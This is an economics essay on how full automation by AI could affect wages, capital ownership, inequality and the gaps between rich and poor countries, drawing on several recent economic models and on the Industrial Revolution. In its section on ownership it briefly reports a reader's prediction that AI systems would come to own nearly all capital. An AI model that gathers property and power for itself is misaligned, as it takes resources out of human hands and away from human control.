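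Wages could keep rising if people and machines remained somewhat different. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up. Immigrants with different skills raise existing workers' total pay, although the workers who compete with them most directly may earn less.

Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, firms build either robots or equipment for human workers. If one-third of the income in the human sector goes to the owners of equipment, wages rise only when that sector's technology improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots improve by 10% a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 5% a year.

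Scarce land worsens the outlook for wages. Investors build more machines until the return just compensates them for waiting and for wear. A worker who can do no more than a machine earns no more than that return, so further progress mostly adds machines and raises rents. Trammell and Korinek find that if land is scarce and machines can fully replace people, wages stagnate even when technology improves human and machine work equally. With landowners receiving 5% of income, the other 95% goes to the owners of capital.

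Wages would also diverge between workers. Korinek and Suh describe a case in which a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most other people's skills. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which AI has so far narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in coding, customer service and writing, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. If AI displaced highly paid professionals first, wages could become more equal, but wealth could become less equal because those professionals own more capital than most people.

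### Who owns the machines

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, whether a worker gains from full automation depends on how much capital they own. Before automation, a worker with the average amount of capital earns 1.40 in wages and 0.73 from capital. If machines suddenly became able to do everything, they would earn 0.50 in wages and 2.30 from capital, a gain of 31%. A worker with no capital would lose 64% of their income. A worker would need about 58% of the average amount of capital to break even.

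Most people own much less than that. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) reports that the wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the shares in listed companies that American households own, while the bottom half hold 1%. Much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which don't help make chips or robots.

Trammell and Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra capital made workers relatively scarce, which raised wages and lowered returns. Full automation would remove that check on inequality. They conclude that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved most and invested for the long run.

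Higher returns would make differences in saving matter more. Suppose two families live entirely from equal amounts of capital, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. At a 5% return, the first is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years. At a 30% return, it is more than seven times as rich. Today the poorer family could build up capital again by saving from wages, but this becomes harder as labour's share of income shrinks.

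Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but calls a labour share of zero a knife-edge case. If people and machines are not perfect substitutes, labour's share falls to zero only if capital grows without limit relative to labour. The return on capital must then always exceed what savers demand plus the cost of replacing old machines. Rapid progress raises that cost by making machines obsolete sooner. Scarce land or energy might also push returns down, so capital's share could stop at 60% or 70%.

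Depreciation would slow the accumulation of capital, but would not obviously stop it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Raising the depreciation rate from 10% to 30% in Korinek and Suh's model cuts long-run growth from 18% to 8%, but capital still grows without limit. Scarce land would not stop this growth either if technology kept improving. Albrecht's objection is stronger against the prediction that labour's share must reach zero than against the prediction that it will fall a long way.

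Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as production needs them, because it would leave them with less capital to work with. Both can be right at different stages. In the first table, losing one machine in ten lowers the wage by about 7% when machines can do 70% of tasks, but leaves it unchanged when they can do all of them.

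Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would still slow growth after full automation. They suggest focusing the tax on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending. Capital could also move abroad faster than it does now. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but in less than one year at a 100% return.

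Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property. One reader's comment on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AI systems, with better information about new kinds of capital, would end up owning nearly all of it. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. Trammell and Patel's essay depends on two large assumptions, that property rights survive the transition and that people remain the owners. If either is wrong, figures on who owns shares today would be little help in predicting who would gain.

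### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average over the past 75 years. They have plenty of workers and little equipment, so imported machines and methods raise output quickly. If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears. In that case, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person.

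Under Korinek and Suh's formula, a country's gains from automation could depend heavily on how much capital it starts with. If no capital moves between countries, full automation would double output in a country with one machine per worker and raise it elevenfold in a country with ten. Before full automation, wages would peak at about 1.5 times their original level in the first country and 4.7 times in the second.

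Foreign investment could narrow the gap in output between countries, but it would do less to narrow the gap in incomes. A robot factory can run almost anywhere with power and materials, so investors might build in countries with cheap land or plentiful sunlight. This would raise the host country's GDP, but the profits would go to the foreign owners, and local people would benefit mainly from taxes and rents. Even the rents may go abroad. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

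Software can narrow the gaps between countries. Copying a trained AI system costs almost nothing, so a country can use one without having developed it. A clinic with few doctors might gain more from medical AI than a well-staffed hospital would. But running the copies still takes chips and electricity, and two countries can't use the same chip at the same time. A country that rents AI from abroad also risks being cut off by the supplier or the supplier's government.

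Trade would spread some of the gains through cheaper goods. Its effect on wages would depend on whether a country's workers compete with the machines or do work the machines don't. Garment workers would have to match the cost of an automated factory abroad, while guides at a famous temple would probably find richer customers.

Timing could matter more than any of this. If one country starts growing by 20% a year while another stays at 3%, the ratio of their incomes more than doubles in five years and rises 4.6-fold in ten. If the second country then starts growing by 20% too, the ratio stays at that level.

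### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

British workers waited decades to share fully in the gains from industry. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages rose by 123%.

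Historians dispute how long and how deep the pause was. They must reconstruct wages from a limited set of jobs and estimate what workers paid for food, clothing and rent. Charles Feinstein estimates that real wages grew very slowly, while Gregory Clark estimates considerably faster growth. On Allen's figures, wages fell by almost a quarter relative to output per worker by 1840. If wages grew faster, as Clark estimates, the gap would be smaller and might have closed sooner.

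Allen's explanation resembles the race in Korinek and Suh's model. New technology raised the demand for capital, so profits grew at the expense of wages. Capitalists saved and invested much of those profits, which eventually gave workers enough equipment to raise their wages.

The gap between countries lasted much longer. The table shows Maddison's estimates of income per person in 1990 dollars.

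| | 1820 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $1,706 | $4,921 |
| India | $533 | $673 |
| China | $600 | $552 |

Britain's income per person rose from about three times India's to more than seven times, although it grew by only 1.1% a year. If one country grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and another grew by 2%, the ratio of their incomes would rise by the same factor in less than six years.

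The most reassuring outcomes of the Industrial Revolution are the least likely to recur under full automation. Wages recovered after 1840 because factories, railways and offices still needed people, so investment made labour scarce. If machines could do all the essential work, more investment would only add more machines. Many poor countries later caught up by offering industry cheap and willing workers, and full automation would remove that advantage too.

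In other respects the comparison may be too gloomy. India stagnated under colonial rule, and steam engines spread far more slowly than software can. Nineteenth-century workers had little political power when the pause began, whereas many workers today can vote for redistribution before their wages fall.

### When the gaps would close

A wage gap would be temporary if investment caught up with automation while people still did some essential work. People could also reserve certain jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but the share of output lost as a result would keep growing.

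The gap would last if machines did all the essential work and a small group owned them. Governments could still prevent poverty without making wealth equal. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. If output per person had grown tenfold and capital earned 95% of it, a 10% tax on capital income would give each person almost as much as the economy produces per person today. Output per person would grow tenfold in 14 years at 18% growth, compared with 78 years at 3%.

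A national tax would do little for people in countries that owned few machines. Their incomes could catch up if they grew faster than incomes in the leading countries for a time, for instance because cheap copies of AI made their workers far more productive before full automation. After full automation, these countries would need a larger share of the world's capital, which they could get by saving more than the leading countries do or through transfers from abroad.
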